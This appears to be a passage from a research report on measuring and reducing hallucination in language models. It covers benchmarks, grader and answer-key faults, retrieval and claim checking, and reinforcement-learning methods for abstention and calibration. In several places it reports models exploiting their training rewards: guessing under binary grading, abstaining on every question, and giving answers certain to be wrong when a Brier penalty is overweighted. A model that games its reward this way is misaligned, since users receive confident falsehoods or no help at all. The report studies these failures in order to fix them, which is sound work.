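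This rate measures something different from the AA-Omniscience rate, despite the shared name. Voss, citing Vectara's leaderboard at second hand, gives rates of 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7% for the newer GPT-5.4. On AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues classed a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models with broad knowledge but low reliability, because it guessed so often. These results could both be right, because a model's ability to keep to a supplied text is different from its ability to recognize gaps in its knowledge.

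Google DeepMind (2025) tests four skills separately in its FACTS suite: recalling facts from the model's own parameters, using search, keeping to a supplied document, and answering questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score, 68.8%. Its error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the search test but only 35% lower on the recall test, a difference that an average over the four tests would not show.

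### Errors in ordinary use

None of these tests measures how often users encounter errors, because none of them samples what users ask. Companies with a popular chatbot can sample real prompts. For its GPT-5 system card (2025), OpenAI gave its models web access and had them answer anonymized prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic. A grading model, also with web access, then listed the factual claims in each response and checked them for errors. OpenAI reported at least one major factual error in 4.8% of responses by GPT-5 when it reasoned at length, compared with 22% for the older model o3. The grader agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims.

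Error rates measured on OpenAI users' conversations reflect what users experience better than any quiz score, but they also depend on what users ask. If people come to trust a model with harder questions, its error rate can rise even if the model hasn't changed. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because OpenAI can't publish its users' conversations.

The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that the company Oumi analysed 4,326 Google searches and found that Google's AI-written summaries were accurate 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. SimpleQA has exactly 4,326 questions, so Oumi almost certainly used that test rather than a sample of real searches. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told The Deep View that the errors amount to misinformation on an industrial scale. But multiplying the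 9% error rate by the number of Google searches wouldn't give the number of false answers, because most people don't search for questions that were picked to be hard. The six-point improvement from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 is more informative, since the questions presumably stayed the same.

Customers may also get a different version of a model from the one that was tested. Many companies run open-weight models for others, and some store the parameters with less precision or limit the length of answers to save money. In Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), 24 of 103 such services scored significantly below the same model run by the testers themselves. The index covers tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents, so it is only indirect evidence about factual errors.

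### Asking the same question again

A chatbot chooses each word with some randomness, so it can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A total score over thousands of questions doesn't show this variation. Jackson and colleagues run AA-Omniscience only once per model because the net scores of a sample of models barely changed over ten repetitions. This is a good reason to trust the total, but the total could stay the same even if a model got different questions wrong each time.

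Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam in November 2026 to measure repeatability directly. The examiners ask each question many times, on easy material such as school arithmetic, simple logic and reading comprehension, and a model earns credit only if it is right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. When one correct answer across the repeated attempts was enough to earn credit, the top twelve models scored between 99.3% and 100%.

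The best model's gap of seven points or more could come from an error rate below 1% per attempt, so it does not mean that the model gets 7% of easy questions wrong. A model with a 99.2% chance of answering any question correctly would, if its attempts were independent, get ten out of ten right on about 92% of questions. With a hundred attempts per question, it would need a 99.92% chance to get the same result. Real errors, though, probably cluster on a few awkward questions. The strict score suits someone who plans to run the same task thousands of times without checking, but it understates the model's reliability for someone who asks once.

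For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then annotated by hand the repeated responses to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested matters such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They judged factuality and consistency separately, and also assessed transparency, timeliness and balance on civic questions.

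Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main piece of misinformation about any of the sensitive topics. The problems included old figures presented as current and rules for one part of the United Kingdom presented as applying to all of it. There were only a few clear failures of consistency, including one in which a model failed to give a coherent answer. Full Fact's 22 questions can reveal kinds of failure but are too few to estimate how common they are. Its method does catch errors that a fixed answer key would miss, because the right answer to a question about benefits or voting rules may change during the ten weeks.

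### Wrong keys, unreliable graders and worn-out questions

Every test with reference answers has some that are wrong. Wei and colleagues had a third worker answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions and estimated from the mismatches that about 3% of the set was faulty. Artificial Analysis corrected two answer keys in the 25-question long-document part of its Endpoint Accuracy Index. At the same time, it raised the number of runs per question from 10 to 25, and the average margin of error shrank from ±4.7 to ±2.6 points. More runs reduce the effect of chance, but if the key is wrong, a correct answer will be marked wrong in every run.

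Wrong answer keys matter more as models improve. Suppose that 2% of the keys in AA-Omniscience were wrong, and that Fable 5.2 gave the correct answer to all of those questions. Its actual results would be 81% correct and 10% wrong, for a net score of 71, and one in six of its recorded errors would be due to wrong keys. The same faults would have made little difference in 2025, when GPT-5 got about half of the questions wrong.

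An AI grader makes some errors of its own, especially at the boundaries between grades. If a stricter grader marked "25" as wrong when the correct answer was 24.8, the model's hallucination rate would rise and its net score would fall. Jackson and colleagues compared several candidates with human graders and picked Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with the humans most closely. The current version of AA-Omniscience uses GPT-5.6 Luna. A grader might also favour models from its own company. To limit this, Artificial Analysis splits the judging in one of its other tests among models from three companies. AA-Omniscience has only one grader, but the risk is smaller because the grader compares each answer with a short reference answer instead of deciding which of two essays is better.

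Questions also become less useful over time. Once nearly every model gets a question right, it no longer separates them, and once a question is public, it can end up in training data. For version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and all 600 that it had published, revised ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones. The set shrank from 6,000 questions to 3,000. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that models scored 2 points lower on average as a result, though half of them lost less than about 0.6. The models had not changed, so a chart that joins scores from the two versions would wrongly suggest that they had got worse.

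Tests that a company runs on its own models can have all these faults without outsiders finding out. Stanford researchers have criticized OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark because the company did not explain its method. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025), OpenAI only briefly described an earlier test, PersonQA, a set of questions about people. It reported that o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% on this test, compared with 16% for the older o1. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong, and o3's accuracy was indeed higher, at 59% compared with 47%. But without the questions and grading rules, outsiders can't tell how many of the extra errors were serious, or whether the reference answers were right.

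Keeping questions secret is reasonable because it keeps them out of training data. Artificial Analysis also keeps most of its questions private, but it publishes its formulas, its grading categories and a sample of questions that anyone can run. Across 86 models, net scores on the public sample and the private questions correlated at 0.991. Artificial Analysis adjusted the sample to match the private set, which partly explains the close agreement. The sample still lets developers check a published score approximately, which PersonQA's short description did not allow.

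## Checking answers against outside sources

A model benefits from an outside source only if it finds the right page and reads it correctly. Developers use outside sources before the model writes, to give it text to work from, and after it has written a draft, to check the draft's claims.

### From a question to a cited answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds relevant text and places it in front of the model before the model answers. Suppose a user asks how long the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in the US state of Washington, stood before it collapsed. It opened on 1 July 1940 and fell on 7 November, so the answer is just over four months. A typical system reaches it in four steps:

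1. The model turns the question into a search query, such as "first Tacoma Narrows Bridge opening and collapse dates".
2. A search engine returns web pages, or a program searches a stored collection of passages. Many such programs convert the query and every passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and pick the passages closest to the query.
3. The program adds the best passages to the prompt, each with a label, and tells the model to rely on them.
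4. The model writes its answer and attaches to each claim the label of the passage that supports it.

The model uses the passages as extra text when predicting the next token. None of this changes its parameters, and it can still use what it learned in pretraining instead.

Each step can introduce an error. If the query leaves out the word "first", the search may return pages about the replacement bridge, which opened in 1950. A blog may give the wrong date, and a model that copies it makes a factual error while staying faithful to its source. The model can also misread a good source. If it counts from the start of construction in 1938, it will answer "two years", which is both a factual error and a faithfulness error. Finally, the model may give the right answer but cite an article on the physics of the collapse that doesn't include the opening date, so a reader can't use the citation to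 confirm the answer.

A search agent is a model that repeats the first two steps, reading what it finds and then deciding whether to search again. It could take the opening date from one page and the date of the collapse from another. Repeated searching lets it recover from a bad query, but each extra page is another chance to misread something.

### Checking a finished draft

Suppose instead that the model writes from memory: "The bridge stood for just over four months. One driver died when it fell." In verification after drafting, the model splits the text into single claims that make sense alone and searches for evidence on each one, as the LongFact grading program does. It then revises any claim the evidence contradicts, whereas the grading program scores the claims. A search would show that the only death was a dog called Tubby, and the model would correct the second sentence. Retrieval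 might have missed this error, because the user never asked about deaths and the original query did not cover them.

A checker can choose a bad query, trust a poor source or misread a passage, just as a model can when it searches before writing. Splitting the text adds another risk. If the program fails to replace "the bridge" with the full name, the checker may find the 1950 bridge, which still stands, and "correct" a true statement. A checker that finds nothing may also delete a true claim, although a failed search does not show that the claim is false. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of long answers with citations, describes this problem with computer code. When its checker searched the web for a single function call, it could report "not found" because the answer's own code defined the function. *HalluHard* therefore gives the checker the whole response.

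### How much search helps

Browsing cut errors sharply when OpenAI tested its GPT-5 generation on LongFact prompts and FActScore biographies. On the biographies, the older model o3 had a hallucination rate of 24.2% without browsing and 5.7% with it. The rate fell from 37.7% to 5.1% for o4-mini, and from 3.7% to 1.0% for GPT-5 when it reasoned at length. Both tests judge single claims, so these rates are best read as shares of claims. Browsing helped most where the models had made the most errors. However, FActScore is an easy test for a model with a browser, because it asks about people who have Wikipedia pages, and the model can find most of what it needs on one page.

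*HalluHard* sets a harder task, with 950 seed questions about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding. Each seed question has two follow-ups, so the model responds three times, with its earlier responses kept in context. Except in coding, the model must cite a source for every factual claim. A judging program then searches the web, opens the cited works (including PDFs) and checks whether they support the claim.

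To limit costs, the researchers tested each model on 100 seed questions in each of these three subjects and checked up to five claims per response, for a maximum of 1,500 per subject. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. A true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, which makes this test stricter than most. For coding, the rate is the share of 600 responses that contain at least one invented installation step, import or function call.

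The table gives hallucination rates in per cent. An arrow shows the change from no search to search.

| Model | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 → 33.0 | 84.0 → 29.6 | 85.6 → 29.2 | 25.7 → 29.0 | 60.0 → 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.5 → 35.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 | 74.0 → 48.8 | 32.2 → 15.8 | 53.8 → 38.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
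| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
| Kimi K2, reasoning | 70.0 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 61.8 | 80.1 |

Across the 15 configurations without search, the averages ranged from 53.8% to 85.1%. The researchers tested only two models with search. They did not test Gemini with search because their judge could not open the links Google's search service returned, and they excluded the open-weight models because the services that run them had no built-in search.

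Search halved the average error rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. In two of the eight comparisons, GPT-5.2 on legal cases and Opus 4.5 on coding, the rate was higher with search. Those gaps were two or three points and could easily be chance with samples of this size. The results suggest that search helps a great deal on research and medical questions, but they don't show that it helps on every subject.

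Secondary reports from July 2026 disagree on whether search helped or hurt Claude Fable 5 on this benchmark. The paper came out in February, four months before Fable 5, so it has no score that could settle the question. The large gain for Opus 4.5 makes a benefit plausible, but Opus 4.5 is a different model, and the way each model searches clearly matters.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

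The judge records separately whether a claim's reference is wrong and whether the cited content fails to support the claim. On research questions, search cut wrong references from 28.1% of claims to 6.4% for GPT-5.2, and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. The share of claims that the cited content failed to support fell much less for GPT-5.2, from 73.8% to 51.6%, than for Opus 4.5, from 83.9% to 29.5%.

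These categories overlap, since a work that does not exist cannot support anything. If a claim counts as hallucinated when it fails either check, subtracting the claims with wrong references from the hallucinated total leaves those that cite a real work that does not support them. With search, that share hardly moved for GPT-5.2, from about 47% of all claims to 46%, but it halved for Opus 4.5, from about 45% to 23%. Search did remove most of GPT-5.2's wrong references, so far more of its claims cited real works, and the share of those that misreported their source fell from about 66% to 49%. A user who checks only that the reference exists would miss most of GPT-5.2's remaining errors.

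The researchers point to PDFs as one cause. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved, so a model might see only a title and abstract and guess the rest. Opus 4.5 also cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT-5.2 more often retrieved research papers, which probably explains part of Opus 4.5's lead. An encyclopedia article is easier to read and quote correctly, but it may be the worse source for a question about what a particular study found, and the hallucination rate doesn't account for that difference.

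Errors can also spread through a conversation. In the subjects that require citations, hallucination rates rose from one response to the next, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first response reappeared later. This is a good reason to verify each response before the conversation continues, because a model's earlier mistakes become part of the text it works from. In coding, hallucination rates fell as the conversation went on. Those conversations start with a broad request and narrow to a single function or bug, which leaves less room for invention.

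### Why search agents guess when a search fails

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually train search agents with binary grading. An agent that has searched five times and found nothing therefore gets no more reward for admitting it than for giving a wrong answer, so search agents guess. Kalai and colleagues gave the same explanation for guessing by models in general.

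The researchers built their agent on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples of a stronger model searching and reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning on 5,000 questions, letting it search Wikipedia. On three sets of questions that require combining several facts, the agent with no reward for abstaining was right 55% of the time, was wrong 44% of the time, and abstained on only 1% of questions.

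An obvious repair is to give abstention a fixed reward between 0 and 1. But the same reward then applies to a question the agent nearly always gets right and to one it nearly always gets wrong. The researchers' method, AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning), sets a different reward for each question. Before the main training, they run a version of the agent that never abstains and estimate p, its chance of answering each training question correctly. They treat any value below 0.05 as 0.05. The basic reward for abstaining is then

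1 − p^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. Suppose the agent answers a question correctly in 30% of trial runs. With γ = 1, abstaining earns 0.7, which beats the 0.3 that the agent can expect from answering. With γ = 0.2, p^γ is about 0.79, so abstaining earns only 0.21 and answering is the better choice. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.2 moves the break-even point from a 50% chance of being right to about 25%. Zhang and colleagues want this push because giving up is much easier for an agent than carrying out a long search, and training tends to find the easy option.

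The estimate of p stays fixed, but a second adjustment changes the reward for abstaining according to how often the agent currently abstains. The formula implies an expected share of abstentions in each batch of training questions. If that share is 20% and the agent abstains on 60%, the reward for abstaining on the example question drops from 0.21 to −0.39. If the agent abstains on only 10%, the reward rises to 0.61. As a side effect, while the reward is negative, training favours a wrong answer, which earns 0, over an honest "not enough information".

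The table shows results per 100 questions, calculated from the published averages.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 44 | 1 | 12 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 49 | 27 | 24 | 22 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 44 | 14 | 42 | 30 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 53 | 28 | 19 | 25 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 46 | 16 | 38 | 30 |

With γ = 0.2, AWA-RL removed 16 wrong answers and lost two correct ones, a very good exchange for most purposes. A fixed reward of 0.2 left about as many errors but lost six correct answers. Zhang and colleagues prefer γ = 0.2 because it has the best F-score, calculated as in SimpleQA. The net score is highest at γ = 1, where AWA-RL only ties with a fixed reward of 0.6. AWA-RL's advantage is clearest for developers who want an agent that still answers most questions.

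The better argument for AWA-RL is its stability. When the researchers skipped the 5,000 examples and went straight to reinforcement learning, a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining led the agent to abstain on 99.9% of questions. Such a small reward probably had this effect because the training method compares several attempts at the same question and rescales their rewards relative to one another. If seven attempts fail and one abstains, a reward of 0.05 reinforces the abstention as strongly as a reward of 1 would reinforce a lone correct answer. With AWA-RL at γ = 0.2, also without the examples, the agent abstained on 25% of questions and answered 46% correctly, compared with 49% correct when abstaining earned nothing.

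Adding unanswerable questions to the training data was not an adequate substitute. When these questions made up 30% of the data, the agent trained without the initial examples abstained on 52% of test questions, while the agent trained with those examples abstained on 2%. All these results come from one small model and one kind of task. A developer would also have to find a suitable γ by trial and error.

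### Training confidence in answers based on documents

A model that abstains at the right times can still be far too confident in the answers it gives. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, studied models that receive a question with documents and must answer or say "I don't know". Confidence here is the average probability the model gave to the tokens in its answer. In a preliminary test of Llama-3-8B, more confident answers were more often right, but many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8. The model also abstained on some questions that it usually got right when it tried.

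CalibraRL adjusts the rewards for both correct and wrong answers according to the model's confidence. A correct answer starts at 1 and a wrong one at −1. Training then subtracts half the squared difference between the model's confidence and the ideal value, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confident mistake therefore scores lower than a hesitant one.

Abstaining earns a reward of q − 0.5, where q is the probability that the model's true success rate on the question is below 50%. The calculation of q starts with every success rate equally likely, then updates on the correct and wrong answers among the model's other attempts at the same question. The table applies the default settings to a few cases.

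| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, confidence 0.9 | 0.995 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.3 | −1.045 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.9 | −1.405 |
| Abstains; other attempts 1 correct, 4 wrong | 0.39 |
| Abstains; other attempts 4 correct, 1 wrong | −0.39 |
| Abstains; no other attempt gave an answer | 0 |

CalibraRL never rewards an abstention less than a wrong answer, so it avoids the side effect of AWA-RL's batch correction. It also uses the model's latest attempts as evidence, so the reward for abstaining on a question falls as the model learns to answer it. AWA-RL's estimate for each question would not change.

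CalibraRL produced more precise answers and fewer hallucinations than the competing methods on three sets of questions. It also reduced expected calibration error by an average of 30.8% across two models. To calculate this error, researchers group answers by confidence and average the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. The error in the preliminary Llama test was 0.318, and a 30.8% reduction would leave it at 0.22, still a gap of 22 percentage points. The measure covers only the questions a model answers, so some of the improvement could come from abstaining on questions where the model used to be overconfident.

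Users benefit from better-calibrated confidence only if an application shows it to them or acts on it. The trained model writes either an answer or "I don't know", without applying a confidence threshold.

### What checking costs

Retrieval before writing may need only one search, while verification needs at least one per claim. Checking a biography with 30 claims at two searches per claim would take 60 searches, plus a judgement on each claim and a rewrite. *HalluHard* sampled five claims per response to keep costs down. Correcting a whole answer requires checking every claim, and the user has to wait for this to finish.

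Longer reasoning is an unreliable substitute for a source. On legal cases without search, Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 46.2% at low reasoning effort and 44.8% at high effort. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 25.7% at high effort, below its 35.6% with search at the default effort, but its rate was higher at medium effort than at low effort. Developers can also use retrieval only during training, to compute rewards, so that the model does not have to retrieve documents for every answer it gives users.

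Zhang and colleagues warn that misinformation in the collection an agent searches can shape what the agent treats as true. They also expect AWA-RL to make models abstain more often on topics they know less well, such as minority cultures and languages with little written text. Abstaining does less harm than giving a false answer, but people who ask about these topics would more often get no answer.

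A model cannot search for every statement it makes, and it doesn't need to. Looking up the capital of France, for example, would only add delay. But choosing which statements to check is difficult, because the model has to identify which ones it is likely to get wrong.

A system that searches only when the model seems unsure could skip the questions that most need a search. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, *HalluHard* tested models on invented artworks and papers, and on real but obscure ones, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to make things up about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure work appears in the training text just enough to encourage a guess. Such a system would also skip the wrong answers that Llama-3-8B gave with a confidence above 0.8.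 For high-stakes claims such as drug doses and court citations, it is safer to require a search every time.

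## Training a model to say that it does not know

A model that has no search tool, or whose search finds nothing, has to answer from memory or abstain. Developers can train the model to make this choice, or leave the model as it is and add a program that withholds the answers most likely to be wrong.

### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The supervised approach turns a model's own successes and failures into training examples. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) asked models of 3 to 13 billion parameters each training question once and compared the answer with the key. Each training example was the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. In a variant that later researchers took up, an admission of ignorance replaces the answer when the model was wrong, so the tuned model abstains.

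On three sets of questions with no valid answer, the tuned models declined between 87% and 99% of the time, compared with 1% to 35% for models fine-tuned in the ordinary way. But a model that always declined would score 100% on these sets.

One sampled answer is a poor measure of what a model knows. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, it has a 40% chance of being trained to sound unsure about it. More samples reduce this noise, but the developer still has to choose a cut-off. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared their method with their own version of R-Tuning, which used "I don't know" as the label only if all 256 sampled answers to a question were wrong. Under this rule, a question that the model gets right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of counting as known. Fine-tuning then trains the model to state a fact it almost never recalls, a practice Gekhman and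 colleagues found harmful.

Labels also become outdated, because they describe the original model and fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the multiple-choice questions it already answered most accurately and confidently, then tested it again. The probability it gave the right option rose on 69% of the questions where that probability had been below 0.5. This includes small rises, such as from 0.1 to 0.2, so the model still didn't know many of the answers. But where it had learned the answer, an "I don't know" label would train it to withhold that answer.

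Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which this kind of fine-tuning cut accuracy on TriviaQA from 45% to 29%. To avoid this loss, they first do a trial round of fine-tuning and drop every question on which the model improved from the "I don't know" set. From the rest, they keep the questions on which the model's answers were least certain, because otherwise very similar questions end up with opposite labels. This removes many bad labels, but the remaining ones stay fixed throughout the real training.

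### Rewarding three outcomes

Reinforcement learning does not need fixed labels, because the model generates new answers throughout training. TruthRL gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The training algorithm samples several responses to each question and calculates an "advantage" for each one:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

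The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

The table shows one update for each of three possible groups of four responses. The binary reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

| Sampled responses | Advantages with a binary reward | Advantages with a three-way reward |
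|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong, 1 abstention | wrong 0, abstention 0 | wrong −0.58, abstention +1.73 |
| 1 correct, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | correct +1.73, wrong −0.58, abstention −0.58 | correct +1.51, wrong −0.90, abstention +0.30 |
| 2 correct, 1 wrong, 1 abstention | correct +1, wrong −1, abstention −1 | correct +0.90, wrong −1.51, abstention −0.30 |

The binary reward never favours abstaining, and discourages it whenever a response in the group is correct. The three-way reward favours abstaining when wrong answers outnumber correct ones, so the break-even point is a 50% chance of being right, as the threshold rule implies for a penalty of 1. Wei and colleagues say that abstention is penalized in any group with a correct response, but the middle row is a counterexample. As the model improves on a question, its samples move from the first row towards the last, and the same reward stops favouring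 abstention without any relabelling.

Wei and colleagues trained their models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that comes with up to 50 web pages per question, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows results per 100 questions for Llama-3.1-8B when it was given documents, averaged over the four tests.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
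| No further training | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 | −16.4 |
| R-Tuning | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 | −8.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, three-way reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 25.6 |

Training with the three-way reward produced about 8 fewer correct answers and 29 fewer wrong ones than training with the binary reward. On CRAG alone, it cut the original model's wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. Without documents, the average share of correct answers barely changed (32.1% before, 31.0% after), although wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%. Most of the extra correct answers therefore probably came from practice at reading documents. Qwen2.5-7B's share of correct answers without documents, however, fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

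Two further experiments suggest that training works better when it uses the model's current answers. When the team added a reward for abstaining on questions they had labelled as unknown before training, the average net score fell from 25.6 to 23.2, which they attribute to the labels going out of date. Preference tuning on a fixed set of responses scored −10.1. Refreshing the set between rounds raised the score to 12.6 after three rounds, but it fell to −2.0 after a fourth.

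They also varied the reward for abstaining. On CRAG, raising it from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8%, but also correct answers from 56.6% to 50.5%. A reward of 0 gave the best net score, as expected, because the training reward is then identical to the net score. The result therefore does not show that 0 is the right value for a medical assistant.

Abstention training also does little for facts that a model states correctly when asked about them alone but gets wrong in the middle of a long chain of reasoning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, studied two 4-billion-parameter models and found that nearly 70% of the models' hallucinated cases were of this kind.

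### Rewarding stated confidence

"I don't know" tells a user nothing about whether the model's best guess had a 45% or a 5% chance of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to answer every question and write down its confidence as a number. Their reward is

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared difference is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. CalibraRL uses a similar term but takes confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

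Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting a question right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

A model scores highest on average when it states its true chance of being right. If that chance is p, its average score is p², so it also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

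Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from which they had sometimes removed the relevant paragraphs. It answered 62.1% correctly, compared with 63.0% after training for correctness alone, but its expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.40 for the base model. An error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

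A separate model trained to predict whether the ordinary reinforcement-learning model's answers were right did nearly as well, with errors of 0.07 on the original task and 0.24 on the others. Its main disadvantage was that it required running two large models.

If the Brier term has too much weight relative to the reward for correctness, a model can do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong. When the Brier term has weight k, a model that accurately states its chance p of being correct earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. With k = 2 this is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, earns 0.

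*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in Qwen2.5-3B. On the easier questions in DeepMath, a maths dataset, accuracy was 51% with k = 1 and about zero with k = 2. Models trained with badly balanced rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On another maths dataset, k = 2 did no visible harm, so a badly balanced reward can cause this failure but does not always do so.

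Tan and colleagues also connect confidence rewards to the threshold rule. A stated confidence of 0.7 can count as an answer at every threshold t below 0.7 and an abstention at every higher one. Scoring the same question at every threshold from 0 to 1, weighting each score by 2(1 − t), and adding them up gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues use. Training on this reward therefore prepares a model for any penalty a user might later choose.

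### When a model learns to abstain on everything

Three-way rewards can also fail completely. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule-based one, the model answered no CRAG questions correctly, answered 3.6% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* how a model can reach this state and why it is then hard to train the model out of it.

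They treat the decision to answer as a gate that opens with probability P. Training adjusts a number v that sets this probability, with P = 1/(1 + e^−v). The argument has four steps:

1. If the model's chance of being right is q and a wrong answer costs λ, answering earns m = q − λ(1 − q) on average. Abstaining earns 0, so the expected reward is P × m.
2. A small increase in v changes P at the rate P(1 − P). The reward therefore pushes on v with a force of P(1 − P) × m.
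3. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, called a KL penalty, with strength β. It pulls v back towards its original value v₀ with a force of P(1 − P) × β(v − v₀).
4. The total force is P(1 − P) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. As the model answers less often, it receives fewer of the rewards that could train it to answer again, and the effect of the KL penalty shrinks at the same rate.

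P can fall even on questions the model can answer, because a language model uses the same parameters for every question. If each question had its own gate, P would rise wherever m is positive. Suppose instead that all questions share one gate, the penalty is 3, and the model has a 20% chance of being right on six questions in ten and a 90% chance on the other four. Answering earns an average of −2.2 on a hard question and +0.6 on an easy one, which comes to −1.08 across all ten. Because that average is negative, training lowers P on the easy questions as well as the hard ones.

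An ideal policy would answer only the easy questions and earn an average reward of 0.24. In this training run, the average reward climbs from about −1 towards 0, which would look like progress to a developer. The climb is slow because P falls more slowly as it gets smaller. When P is small, v falls at a rate proportional to P, so P falls at a rate proportional to P². P therefore falls roughly as 1/t, where t is training time, and each halving of P takes about as long as all the training before it.

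The KL penalty is too weak to keep the model from abstaining on every question. For a model that originally answers 88% of questions, abstaining on all of them incurs a penalty of β × ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1β. With β = 0.05, at the high end of what Che and colleagues consider typical, that is 0.11 points, while abstaining raises the reward in this example by about 0.95 points.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as TruthRL does, causes a further problem when answers become rare. In a group of seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 9 or 1, because the standard deviation scales with the penalty. A single correct answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. The model therefore learns to answer when its confidence is above 50%, even if the developer chose a penalty that calls for 90%.

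Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions and an update that does not divide by the standard deviation. The model's first token determined whether it answered or abstained, so they could read P directly. On 500 questions the model could answer reliably, the median P fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of these questions right. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the drop in P and that the model had not lost the facts.

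A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten updates. The model began answering again after about 6,000 more updates, so the collapse need not be permanent, but few developers would wait that long.

The theory predicts collapse only if answering every question loses points on average. This may be why TruthRL usually avoided it. Its penalty was only 1, and on CRAG with documents the original Llama model gave slightly more correct answers than wrong ones. But the rule-based grader probably marked many correct answers as wrong, which would have made answering lose points on average. Strong models can also lose points by answering every question if the penalty is high enough, as Claude Fable 5.2 would on AA-Omniscience with a penalty of 9. AWA-RL's adjustable reward for abstaining is another way to prevent collapse.

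The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to remove abstention from training altogether. The model must answer every question and report a confidence c, and the application later hides answers whose confidence is below a cut-off. The reward is

α × correct + 1 − (correct − c)²

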